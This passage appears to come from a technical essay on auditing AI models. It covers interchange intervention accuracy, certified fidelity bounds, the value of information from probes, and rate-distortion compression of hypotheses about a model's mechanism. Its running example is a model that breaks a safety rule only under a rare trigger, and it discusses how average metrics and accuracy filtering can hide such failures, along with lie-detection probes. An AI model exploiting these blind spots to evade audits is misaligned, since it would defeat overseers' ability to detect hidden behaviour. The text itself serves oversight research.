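Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without describing it, so they don't have to choose among explanations. For each model, they create variants by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then compare activations to see whether a model resembles its own variants more closely than it resembles the other model. On the sentence-completion task, a score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two models. Pairs within one family (GPT-2 or Pythia) averaged 0.92, pairs within the other averaged 0.73, and pairs across the two families averaged 0.13.

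An auditor could use this to decide whether findings about a small model carry over to a larger one. But the comparison relies on linear similarity between activations, so it needs the same kind of justification as a linear map.

### Averages and rare triggers

Suppose an auditor tests an alignment on 10,000 pairs of inputs, 100 of which involve a rare trigger, and measures an IIA of 98%. The 200 pairs that failed may include every trigger pair, in which case IIA would be 0% on the trigger pairs and about 99% on the rest. Even an overall IIA of 99% allows 100 failures, enough to cover all the trigger pairs. The auditor would need an overall IIA of 99.9% to be sure that at least 90 of the trigger pairs had passed.

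Li and colleagues show how a partial match can produce a fairly high average. They trained a small language model to evaluate a formula of the form "(X and Y) or Z", where each letter stands for a condition that is true half the time. Their search for the formula's output found a feature at an early position in the model that tracked only Z, and this alignment had an IIA of about 0.78.

The score was so high because copying Z alone gives the wrong result only when Z is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "X and Y". If the conditions are independent, this happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of pairs, which would give an IIA of about 0.81. Whenever "X and Y" is false, the formula reduces to Z, so a feature for Z looks exactly like a feature for the output.

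Li and colleagues found the pattern by drawing a graph of the inputs. They connected two inputs if copying the feature in either direction gave the predicted output, then searched for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected. They found two groups, split by whether "X and Y" was true or false. They added "X and Y" as a variable to the high-level model and repeated the procedure, which eventually recovered the whole formula.

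The method also worked on larger models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis that it finds the answer by the statement's position held for the first three statements and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature meant to represent the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. An auditor who saw only the averages would have missed where these interpretations could be trusted.

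The procedure's weak point for an audit is its first step, where Li and colleagues keep only inputs that the model answers correctly. They do this so that mistakes at the task don't count as failures of the interpretation, but those mistakes may be what the auditor is looking for. If 50 of 10,000 inputs contain a trigger, and the model breaks the safety rule on all 50 and answers the rest correctly, its accuracy is 99.5% and the filter removes every violation. The auditor can keep these inputs by writing the suspected violation into the high-level model and counting an output as correct if it matches that model's prediction. The method still needs enough trigger inputs in the sample to form a group.

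### What a certified bound covers

A measured IIA is also only an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides bounds on the true average. The auditor first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur, then draws tests accordingly. If the auditor fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, the measured average lies within

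√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one, except with probability δ. For 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured 98% means a true average between 96.6% and 99.4%.

An auditor who watches the results and stops when they look good can't use this formula, because each extra check is another chance to get a good result by luck. Asiaee's simplest bound that holds whenever the auditor stops is about 3.4 points here. Another version, which is tighter when scores vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

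The declared interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original under interchange interventions. The two agreed 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%. An auditor would therefore learn very little from a certificate that omitted the swap rate.

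Asiaee's method also lets an auditor look harder for failures without changing the declared average. Suppose the source input contains the trigger in 1% of the declared interventions. The auditor draws half the tests from the declared distribution and half from trigger cases alone, so trigger cases make up 50.5% of all tests. The auditor then weights each trigger test by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other test by 2.

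This gives the auditor thousands of trigger cases to inspect, but together they still count for only 1% of the average. The average can therefore be certified at 98% even if every one of them fails. To address this, the auditor needs a separate claim about trigger cases. If all 100 trigger pairs in the earlier sample had passed, and the auditor had decided beforehand to count them separately, the auditor could have claimed with 95% confidence that fidelity on such pairs was at least 97%. This only works for a trigger that the auditor has thought of.

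The bounds also don't protect against an overly flexible map. The map for First and Differ passes every test, so it would receive an excellent certificate. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the abstraction captures the network's causal structure, and claims only the first.

### When a small error changes the best action

The easiest way for an abstraction to reach zero error is to discard all the information in the detailed model. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, consider a high-level model with one variable that has one value. It can never conflict with the detailed model, because only one result is possible. In their example, a simple model of smoking and health has an error of 0.385, so anyone who just minimised error would choose the single-value model instead.

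Several measures have been proposed for different uses. One detects lost information by translating the high-level result back into the detailed model's terms and comparing it with the detailed result. A lab can ignore that loss if it needs only a coarse health index, but not if it will feed the result into further detailed calculations.

IIA doesn't measure how wrong an output is. Suppose one alignment fails on 2% of pairs, including every trigger pair, and another fails on 10% of pairs, but only in the wording of harmless answers. The first scores higher, even though the second is better for deciding whether to release the model.

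In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) connects a detailed version of such a problem to a coarser one and shows that the best action in one may not be the best in the other, even if the abstraction is exact.

In the hypothetical release decision below, both models assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes and rank the outcomes in the same order, but the coarse model gives limited use a value halfway between those of harm and full use.

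| Outcome | Value in detailed model | Value in coarse model | Probability if released | Probability if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Limited use | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Full use | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Release has an expected value of 0.90 in both models. Restriction has an expected value of 0.95 in the detailed model and 0.50 in the coarse one, so the best action changes from restriction to release. Every causal prediction in the coarse model is correct, and the mistake is in the values.

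Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such reversals. They add the abstraction's largest error in predicting rewards to the largest change it makes to the rewards themselves. If the total is at most half the gap between the best action and the next best, the best action remains optimal in the abstraction. In the example audit, restricted release is worth 4.6 and withholding, the next best, is worth 0, so the limit is 2.3. If the total error is below that, the value of restricted release in the abstraction stays above 2.3 and the value of withholding stays below it.

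A larger error doesn't necessarily change the decision. If an abstraction undervalued release by 20 points, the error would far exceed the limit, but the recommendation would still be restriction. But 3-point errors could lower the value of restriction to 1.6, raise the value of withholding to 3 and reverse the recommendation. The auditor needs to know which actions the errors affect and in which direction, but IIA doesn't measure this.

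An auditor may still be able to rule out an action using an imprecise abstraction. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues suggest discarding any action whose highest plausible reward is below the lowest plausible reward of another. If every value in the example audit could be wrong by up to 3 points, release would be worth at most 1.4 and restriction at least 1.6. The auditor could rule out release, but would need better evidence to choose between restriction and withholding.

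### Detail that no action can use

A complete abstraction also takes work to build and test. Sun and Toneva note that finding meanings for the parts of a circuit typically takes significant manual effort, and that interpreting larger models requires a prohibitive amount of compute. By Asiaee's formula for a fixed number of tests, an auditor needs about 18,400 tests to estimate one variable's fidelity to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 73,800 to estimate it to within half a point.

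The number of tests needed grows faster than the number of variables, because each extra variable is another chance for a misleading result. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in the results for 100 variables together can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among them, a simple option that Asiaee mentions. Each variable then needs about 41,500 tests for the 1-point margin, or more than 4 million for the whole set. A single variable tested alone needs 18,400.

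In the example audit, telling mechanism A from mechanism B can't change the recommendation as long as the surface cue is always present. An auditor with a deadline would do better to investigate C and D, the mechanisms under which release does harm, unless the developer plans to let customers write their own instructions, which could remove the cue.

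## Valuing a distinction by the decisions it changes

An auditor with limited time has to choose which questions about a model to investigate, and the choice depends on what the answers would be worth. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from choosing an action after seeing a signal instead of before. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) traces the first definition to a 1966 paper by Howard. A signal that could never change the auditor's action has zero value, however much it reveals about the network.

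### Choosing with and without a signal

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the formulas. Let s be the state (in the example audit, the mechanism), a an action, and u(a, s) the utility of that action in that state. Without a signal, the auditor must choose one action for all states, and the best expected utility is

R(none) = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

With a signal V, the auditor first sees a value v and updates the probabilities of the states by Bayes' rule:

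p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v).

The auditor then picks the best action under the updated probabilities. Averaging over everything the signal might show gives

R(V) = E over v of [max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]].

The value of information is R(V) − R(none). It can't be negative for an auditor who reasons correctly, because they can still act as if they hadn't seen the signal.

In the example audit, the best choice without information is restricted release, at 4.6. An auditor who knew the exact mechanism would release under A and B, restrict under C and withhold under D, which gives

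0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.7.

Full information is therefore worth 3.1 points. No investigation of the mechanism can be worth more, so if its expense and delay amount to 4 points, the auditor should skip the investigation and recommend restricted release.

Merging A and B loses none of this value. If the auditor learns only that the mechanism is A or B, the probability of A becomes 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Release is then worth 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 8 = 9.25, against 6 for restriction. The overall expected value is still 0.80 × 9.25 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.7.

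### What an imperfect probe is worth

Real probes misclassify some models. Suppose a probe flags 90% of models that have mechanism C or D, but also 10% of models that have A or B. For each combination of probe result and mechanism, the table gives the probability and each action's contribution to expected utility.

| Result | A | B | C | D | Release | Restricted release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
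| Flag | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.135 | 0.045 | −7.36 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No flag | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 5.76 | 4.30 | 0 |

The auditor restricts after a flag and releases otherwise, for a total of 0.30 + 5.76 = 6.06. The probe is worth 1.46, a little under half the value of full information.

All of that value comes from the models the probe doesn't flag. Without a probe, the auditor recommends restricted release, and a flag doesn't change that recommendation. When there is no flag, the auditor switches from restriction to release and gains 5.76 − 4.30 = 1.46. Because this auditor is cautious by default, the probe helps by showing when the caution is unnecessary.

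A developer who would otherwise have released the model might instead credit the probe with 7.66 points, the difference between 6.06 and the −1.6 that release is worth. But restricting the release without using a probe would have gained 6.2 of those points. Guo and colleagues make the same point about experiments on people. If participants start out doing worse than someone who knows only the prior probabilities, an explanation can seem to help them more than the information allows, even though telling them the prior might have helped as much.

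Accuracy is a poor guide to a probe's value.

| Share of C and D flagged | Share of A and B flagged | Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 10% | 86% | 0 |
| 98% | 30% | 76% | 1.64 |

The probe in the second row is informative but has no value for this decision, because it misses 30% of the dangerous models. Even when it raises no flag, restricting the model is still better than releasing it. With 10% false alarms, a probe has to catch more than about 73% of C and D before the auditor should act on it. The probe in the third row raises three times as many false alarms as the first, but each false alarm loses only the difference between releasing and restricting a safe model (4 points under A, 2 under B). Releasing a model with C or D instead of restricting it loses 42 or 50 points.

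The error rates have to come from models whose mechanism is already known, usually because someone trained them to have it. Each model provides only one example of a mechanism, however many prompts the auditor runs on it. When the signal is as detailed as an activation vector, every vector in the data may occur only once, so a program that memorises which vector went with which state appears to have perfect information. Guo and colleagues avoid this by clustering the signals, calculating expected utility on held-out data, and rejecting any clustering that does noticeably better on the data used to fit it.

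### Signals that are worth more together

The value of a signal depends on which other signals the auditor has. The behavioural tests from the first section show how large this effect can be, assuming each test identifies its mechanism without error.

| Tests the auditor runs | Expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0 |
| Make the input look like ordinary use (finds C) | 4.7 | 0.1 |
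| Lengthen the task (finds D) | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Remove the cue (finds B) | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Remove the cue and lengthen the task | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary use and lengthen the task | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| All three | 7.7 | 3.1 |

Ruling out only one of C and D leaves the risk of the other, and C is the larger risk. Ruling out both makes release safe. An auditor who ranked the tests by their separate values and ran the top two would get 1.1 points instead of the 3.1 available.

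Removing the cue is the best single test. It adds 0.6 points because it can rule out C and D, the dangerous mechanisms. A model that breaks the rule without the cue must have mechanism B, so the auditor can release it. The difference between A and B doesn't affect the recommendation, so this test adds nothing once the other two have shown whether the model has C or D.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, measure what a signal V adds to the information someone already uses. They treat the person's decisions D as a signal, reasoning that any information a person uses will show up as variation in their decisions. The added value is R(D and V) − R(D). For an auditor who already withholds models that fail the long-task test and restricts the rest, R(D) is 5.1. Adding the probe with 90% sensitivity raises this to 6.81, so the probe is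 worth 1.71 to this auditor, more than it is worth alone. An added value near zero can mean that the signal is irrelevant to the decision or that the person already uses the same information.

A diagram of causes and effects can sometimes show that a signal is worthless before anyone assigns numbers. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. If gender has no effect on grades and no link to anything else that does, knowing an applicant's gender can't improve the prediction. A variable has no value if it is independent of the utility given the decision-maker's other observations. For instance, a faint trace left by the training that produced C is useless to an auditor who already knows the mechanism. A diagram can't show that separating A from B is worthless, because that depends on the utilities.

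Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, states as its first proposition that evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it. The firm received findings every fortnight but changed its production system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm lacked repair capacity more than information, although it would have the same record if it chose to bundle many changes into a few updates. If the developer in the example audit had already committed to restricted release, every probe and test in this section would be worth zero.

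### Explanations for an ideal reasoner

A probe's reading is one kind of explanation of a model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that some explanations have no value to an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities and can calculate without limit.

Their main example is a physician who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The physician has a chest X-ray, X, and a model's risk score for it, Y. A program then computes an explanation, Z, perhaps by marking the features that most affected the score. According to the proposition,

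R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y).

The reason is that Z is a garbling of X and Y, meaning a signal that someone could produce from X and Y without knowing anything more about the disease. An ideal reasoner could have run the program unaided. The proof splits the probability of seeing all three signals in state s into two factors:

p(x, y, z | s) = p(z | x, y, s) × p(x, y | s).

The program always turns the same x and y into the same z. The first factor is therefore 1 for that z and 0 for any other, whether or not the patient has the disease, so seeing z doesn't change the probability of disease for someone who already knows x and y. It follows from Blackwell's theorem on comparing signals that z can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who has x and y. The risk score is likewise worthless to an ideal reasoner who has the X-ray, since the model computed the score from it.

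Hullman applies the argument to audits in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. Her example is an auditor who must judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and some labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts. Hullman concludes that an explanation can at best help someone extract what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs.

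### When the unknown state is the model

The physician's unknown state is a disease, which does not change the model, whereas the auditor's unknown state is a fact about the model itself. Two models with different weights can give the same answer to the same prompt but have different activations, so an explanation that draws on activations can differ between them. The factor p(z | x, y, s) then varies with s, and the proof fails.

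The example audit is a counterexample. The model obeys the rule in every standard test under all four mechanisms, so a record of inputs and outputs from those tests does not change the probabilities, and the best expected utility stays at 4.6. Adding the imperfect probe raises it to 6.06. If the proposition applied, the two figures would be equal.

The corollary is even more clearly false. An auditor can tell whether the mechanism is B from the model's reply to a prompt without the cue, but the corollary implies that someone who has the prompts learns nothing from the replies.

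The proposition does hold for an auditor who has the weights and unlimited computing power, because an explanation is then a function of things the auditor already has. Such an auditor could work out the mechanism from the weights and would already be at 7.7. The same is true of an auditor who has the model's replies to every possible input, including inputs without the cue and very long tasks. No real auditor has that record, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling a model's outputs can't efficiently cover the range of possible inputs.

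Hullman also correctly describes explanations as functions of the model, which implies a ceiling on their value set by everything in the model, including its weights. A finite set of transcripts sets a lower ceiling, which an explanation that draws on the internals can exceed. Guo and colleagues' own audit experiment has the structure that causes this problem, because the unknown state is which of two models wrote a text.

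Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access to a model's internals adds in three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks as probes, first on the model's outputs alone and then with more and more of its internals.

In the first audit, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The outputs define this gap, so an auditor with enough of them needs nothing else to estimate it. Access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes.

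In the second, the probe had to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50. With only the model's yes-or-no output, the probe stayed at about 0.50 no matter how much data or computing power it had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05.

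The third audit tested lie detection in four large language models, where some replies followed an instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Part of the gain may come from traces of the instruction in the activations, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. If so, the proposition also fails because the auditor doesn't have all of the model's input.

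These probes are far from ideal reasoners, so some of the gain from internals may come from information that was in the text but hard to extract. The gains also depended on the kind of lie. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who calculates a probe's value from error rates on instructed lies can't assume it holds for a model that lies for some other reason.

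### Reasoners with limited computation

Explanations can also help an auditor who has the weights, because no real auditor can work out everything that follows from them. The prime factors of a large number follow from the number, so an ideal reasoner learns nothing from being told them, but anyone else may save years of calculation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer's computing power and shows that, on this definition, computation can create it. The rule that processing data can't add information depends on an assumption of unlimited computation, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026).

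Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom explanations might help. One works from a blurred version of the evidence, and the explanation makes it easier to learn what the full evidence shows. The other knows the right probabilities but sometimes picks the wrong action, and can use the explanation to judge when to trust the model's prediction. An explanation doesn't help someone who has no idea how explanations relate to the state, unless it directly gives information about the state. For example, hearing that a feature is active won't help an auditor who doesn't know how often it is active in models with mechanism C.

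The evidence that explanations improve people's decisions is weak. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two confidence intervals overlap. An explanation may therefore help people for reasons unrelated to its content. In two other datasets, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points.

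### Setting the variable instead of reading it

So far the auditor could only observe the mechanism. If the auditor can also have it changed, the gain from being able to set it is what Everitt and colleagues call the value of control. With free retraining, the auditor would install mechanism A and release the model for 10 points, so control is worth 10 − 4.6 = 5.4, compared with 3.1 for full information. Control is worth more here because retraining can replace mechanism C, while discovering it only lets the auditor limit the damage.

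The pragmatic rule from the first section is part of pragmatic causal feature learning, a method Kinney and Watson designed for variables that someone can set. It sorts the settings of a cause into two groups, those with the highest expected utility and the rest. It merges effects e₁ and e₂ when u(c, e₁) = u(c, e₂) for every setting c of the cause, where u(c, e) is the utility of setting c followed by effect e.

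The first section gave the probabilities in their smoking example. These are the utilities.

| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 |
| Another brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 |
| No smoking | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

With these utilities, the method merges the two brands and keeps all four ages of death apart, whereas ordinary causal feature learning separates the brands and merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later. Merging those ages wouldn't mislead anyone who is deciding whether to smoke, although Kinney and Watson count it as a mistake. Whatever the person chooses, the two outcomes are as likely as each other, so the merged outcome can take the average of their utilities. For Marlboro, the average is 600 and the combined probability is 0.052, so the merged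 outcome contributes 31.2 to expected utility. Kept apart, the two outcomes contribute −24.7 + 55.9, which is also 31.2. The merger does harm when somebody acts after seeing the outcome, as a life insurer does. In an audit, a filter that blocks leaked passwords but lets blank lines through has to distinguish the two, even if the model produces them equally often.

A more serious weakness of the rule for causes is that it doesn't rank the options below the best one. For a smoker who can't quit, it hides a 43-point difference between the brands (1,772 and 1,729). In the example audit, if retraining can't install mechanism A, the remaining group contains B, C and D, worth 8, 2 and 0 points. An auditor who picked one at random would average 3.3 points instead of the 8 that B gives.

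### What the algorithm keeps

The remedy is already in Kinney and Watson's algorithm. An analyst usually starts with observations and doesn't know the effects of interventions, so the algorithm groups causes by the expected utility that goes with them in the observed data:

1. The analyst supplies observed pairs of cause and effect, with a utility for each pair.
2. The program fits a regression that predicts utility from the cause.
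3. It clusters the causes by their predicted utility.
4. For each effect, it lists the utilities under the different causes, then clusters effects whose lists are similar.

The analyst then sets the cause to each group in turn to find which is best under intervention. Kinney and Watson justify this shortcut by proving a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem. Merging the observed groups is enough to obtain the final division into the best and the rest, except in a set of cases with measure zero.

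The observed groups do not depend on which option is best. If the observed probabilities matched those in the smoking example, 1,772 and 1,729 would go into different groups, provided the clustering was fine enough. An auditor who keeps these groups and the expected utility of each under intervention has a ranking to use when the best option is unavailable. Reducing the groups to "best" and "rest" makes the variable smaller but discards the ranking.

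The pragmatic algorithm also avoids a shortcut in ordinary causal feature learning, which looks for causes with the same average effect and uses this as evidence that their whole distributions of effects are the same. This can be wrong, since an effect that is always 5 has the same average as one that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The pragmatic algorithm needs only average utility, which its regression estimates.

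Kinney and Watson compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated observations of a cause with four equally likely values.

| Value of the cause | Expected utility | Ordinary method | Pragmatic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.25 | separate | merged with 2 |
| −1 | 4.50 | merged with 1 | separate |
| 1 | 7.50 | merged with −1 | separate |
| 2 | 2.25 | separate | merged with −2 |

Both methods produced the groups their definitions imply. Causes −1 and 1 lead to the same effects with the same probabilities, but the utility the agent assigns to those effects depends on the cause. Someone who saw only the ordinary method's merged group and picked a cause from it at random would have an expected utility of 6.00 instead of 7.50. The simulation doesn't test whether the method can guide interventions, because a hidden variable influences both the cause and the effect, and Kinney and Watson report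 only the observed groups.

They also reanalysed data that Chalupka and colleagues had used to study El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The data are 13,140 pairs of maps, with one map in each pair showing wind speeds and the other showing sea surface temperatures. The ordinary method finds four wind patterns, including a westerly one that brings El Niño's warm water and an easterly one, north of the equator, that brings La Niña's cold water. For the pragmatic method, Kinney and Watson invented an agent who strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C. This method also looked for four groups, but the only distinctive wind pattern it found is an extreme version of the westerly one. They conclude that this agent cares mainly about El Niño.

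The agent's preferences may explain much of that result. Its utility is a narrow bell curve around 26°C that is almost flat beyond about 0.3 degrees on either side, so the agent minds 27°C about as much as 30°C. Few real decision-makers would share that indifference. The reanalysis covers only the observed groups because nobody can control the Pacific winds.

### Whether the method only returns the agent's interests

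Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that their method reveals nothing about a system because its groups only reproduce the interests supplied as input. They reply that scientific discovery is itself goal-oriented, including discovering which large-scale states of a system are worth distinguishing.

They could have given a stronger reply for causes, because the groups also depend on the facts. If smoking had no effect on mortality, all three choices would have the non-smoker's probabilities. With the same utilities, Marlboro would be worth about 2,047, another brand 1,997 and not smoking 1,947. The method would put Marlboro in one group and merge the other brand with not smoking. The agent's interests are the same in both cases, and the groups differ because the effects of smoking differ.

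The charge is correct for effects. The rule for merging effects compares utilities and does not use probabilities, as Kinney and Watson themselves point out. An auditor who groups a model's outputs this way would get the same groups for every model with the same possible outputs. The groups reflect which harms the auditor distinguishes, and the auditor could have written them down before looking inside the network.

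## Trading detail against expected loss

In the example audit, an auditor who keeps {A, B}, {C} and {D} apart does as well as one who knows the exact mechanism. A coarser variable would take less work to build and explain, but would sometimes lead to a worse action. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers developed for compressing signals, shows how much loss an auditor must accept for a given saving in detail, measured in bits.

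### The fewest bits for a given loss

The size of a variable in bits is roughly the average number of yes-or-no symbols needed to record its value. A variable with two equally likely values takes 1 bit. If one value occurs 95% of the time, the variable takes only 0.29 bits, because someone recording a long series of values can use short codes for runs of the common value.

An encoder assigns each original state s to a compressed value t, possibly at random. A distortion function, d(s, t), gives a number for how badly t stands in for s. Rate-distortion theory looks for the encoder that uses the fewest bits while keeping average distortion at or below a limit, D:

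minimise I(S; T) over p(t | s), subject to E[d(S, T)] ≤ D.

I(S; T) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the compressed value T gives about the state S. In a hard grouping, where each state has one fixed group, this equals the size of the group variable.

Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2022), in *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, point out that the theory doesn't supply the distortion function. The designer has to choose one, and that choice implicitly determines which details are kept. An auditor with a decision problem can use regret as the distortion function. The compressed value is then the action to take, and its distortion is the utility lost by taking that action instead of the best one.

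| Mechanism | Regret if released | Regret if restricted | Regret if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 10 | 0 |

These figures and the probabilities of the mechanisms determine the average loss of a hard grouping, if the auditor takes the best action for each group.

| Grouping | Bits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction | 0 | 3.1 |
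| D against the rest | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| A and B against C and D | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| A and B, C, D | 0.88 | 0 |
| All four separate | 1.65 | 0 |

Of the 15 ways to group four mechanisms, only those in the first four rows cannot be replaced by a grouping that uses fewer bits without increasing the expected loss. Separating the safe mechanisms from the dangerous ones gives most of the reduction in loss, and then telling C from D reduces it by only another 0.3 points. Some groupings use many bits without reducing the loss. For example, putting A with C and B with D takes 0.93 bits, but restriction is the best action for both groups, so the loss stays at 3.1.

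### The best encoder

An encoder may also choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. To find the best one, the auditor can put a price on information and maximise

E[u(a, s)] − (1/β) × I(S; A).

Maximising average utility is the same as minimising average regret, because the best utility in each state is fixed. With natural logarithms, the information term is the average of ln[p(a | s) / p(a)], where p(a) is the overall probability of action a. The penalty for each bit of information is then 0.69/β points, so a larger β means a smaller penalty.

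Suppose p(a) is fixed for the moment. In a given state, moving a little probability to action a changes the objective in proportion to

u(a, s) − (1/β) × (ln[p(a | s) / p(a)] + 1).

At the optimum, this has the same value for every action in use, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would help. Therefore ln[p(a | s) / p(a)] equals β × u(a, s) plus a constant for that state, which gives the standard solution:

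p(a | s) = p(a) × exp(β × u(a, s)) / Z(s).

Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The best p(a) for a given encoder is the average of p(a | s) over the states. Each equation needs the result of the other, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Calculate p(a | s) for every state from the formula.
3. Average over the states to get a new p(a).
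4. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

With β = 0.2 in the example audit, one bit of detail counts as much as about 3.5 points of expected loss. After one round, the probabilities of releasing, restricting and withholding are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. They settle at 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04, with the following encoder (figures are rounded).

| Mechanism | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
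| A | 78.8% | 20.6% | 0.7% |
| B | 71.3% | 27.8% | 0.9% |
| C | 0.04% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| D | under 0.01% | 55.0% | 45.0% |

This randomised encoder uses 0.37 bits and loses 0.93 points on average. Every hard grouping that uses less than 0.72 bits loses at least 2.6 points. The encoder does better because most of its mistakes lose few points. A 4-point advantage multiplies the odds of an action by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, while a 42-point advantage multiplies them by more than 4,000. The encoder therefore often restricts a model with mechanism A, but almost never releases one with mechanism C.

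As β grows, the encoder comes closer to choosing the best action for each mechanism. If β is below about 0.064, the best encoder always restricts and uses no bits. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) shows a similar switch in an agent that faces two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialised action worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a compromise action is worth 0.7 in both. When 1/β, the penalty on information, is small, the agent picks the specialised action for each task. When 1/β rises past about 0.55, the agent switches quite abruptly to the compromise action, which corresponds to restricted release in the example audit.

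The algorithm can give the wrong answer if it stops early. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated choice among three actions in which all three became equally likely when processing information was penalized heavily. According to Genewein and Braun, an agent that can't process any information should still choose the action that is best on average. The results probably differ because the simulation starts from equal probabilities and runs for a set number of rounds. In the example audit with β = 0.01, one round raises the probability of restriction only from 0.33 to 0.34, although the correct value is 1.

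Randomising saves work only when someone encodes many decisions together. An auditor who tosses a coin to decide whether to release or restrict a single model saves no work. For a single audit, the randomised curve is a benchmark, and the hard groupings are the practical options.

### Utility, outcomes or effects

An auditor who can't state utilities can still compress the mechanism by choosing something else to preserve.

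| What to preserve | Measure | What the auditor has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | E[u(a, s)] | Actions, utilities and probabilities |
| Information about an outcome Y | I(T; Y) | The outcome, and how often it occurs with each state |
| Information about the effects of interventions on Y | I(Y; do(T)) | The outcome, the effects of interventions, and a weight for each intervention |

The information bottleneck compresses a variable X into T while preserving information about an outcome Y. It minimises I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y). Larsson and colleagues explain that the outcome replaces the distortion function.

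Choosing the outcome can still be a judgment about what matters. Suppose the auditor sets Y to "the model would break the rule in some permitted use", and the cue is always present. Y is then false under A and B and true under C and D, so the information bottleneck can merge C with D without losing information about Y. The auditor would lose 0.3 points, because C calls for restriction and D for withholding. If Y is instead the whole pattern of results in the four test conditions, preserving all the information about Y requires keeping all four mechanisms separate, which takes 1.65 bits, although 0.88 bits would be enough for the release decision.

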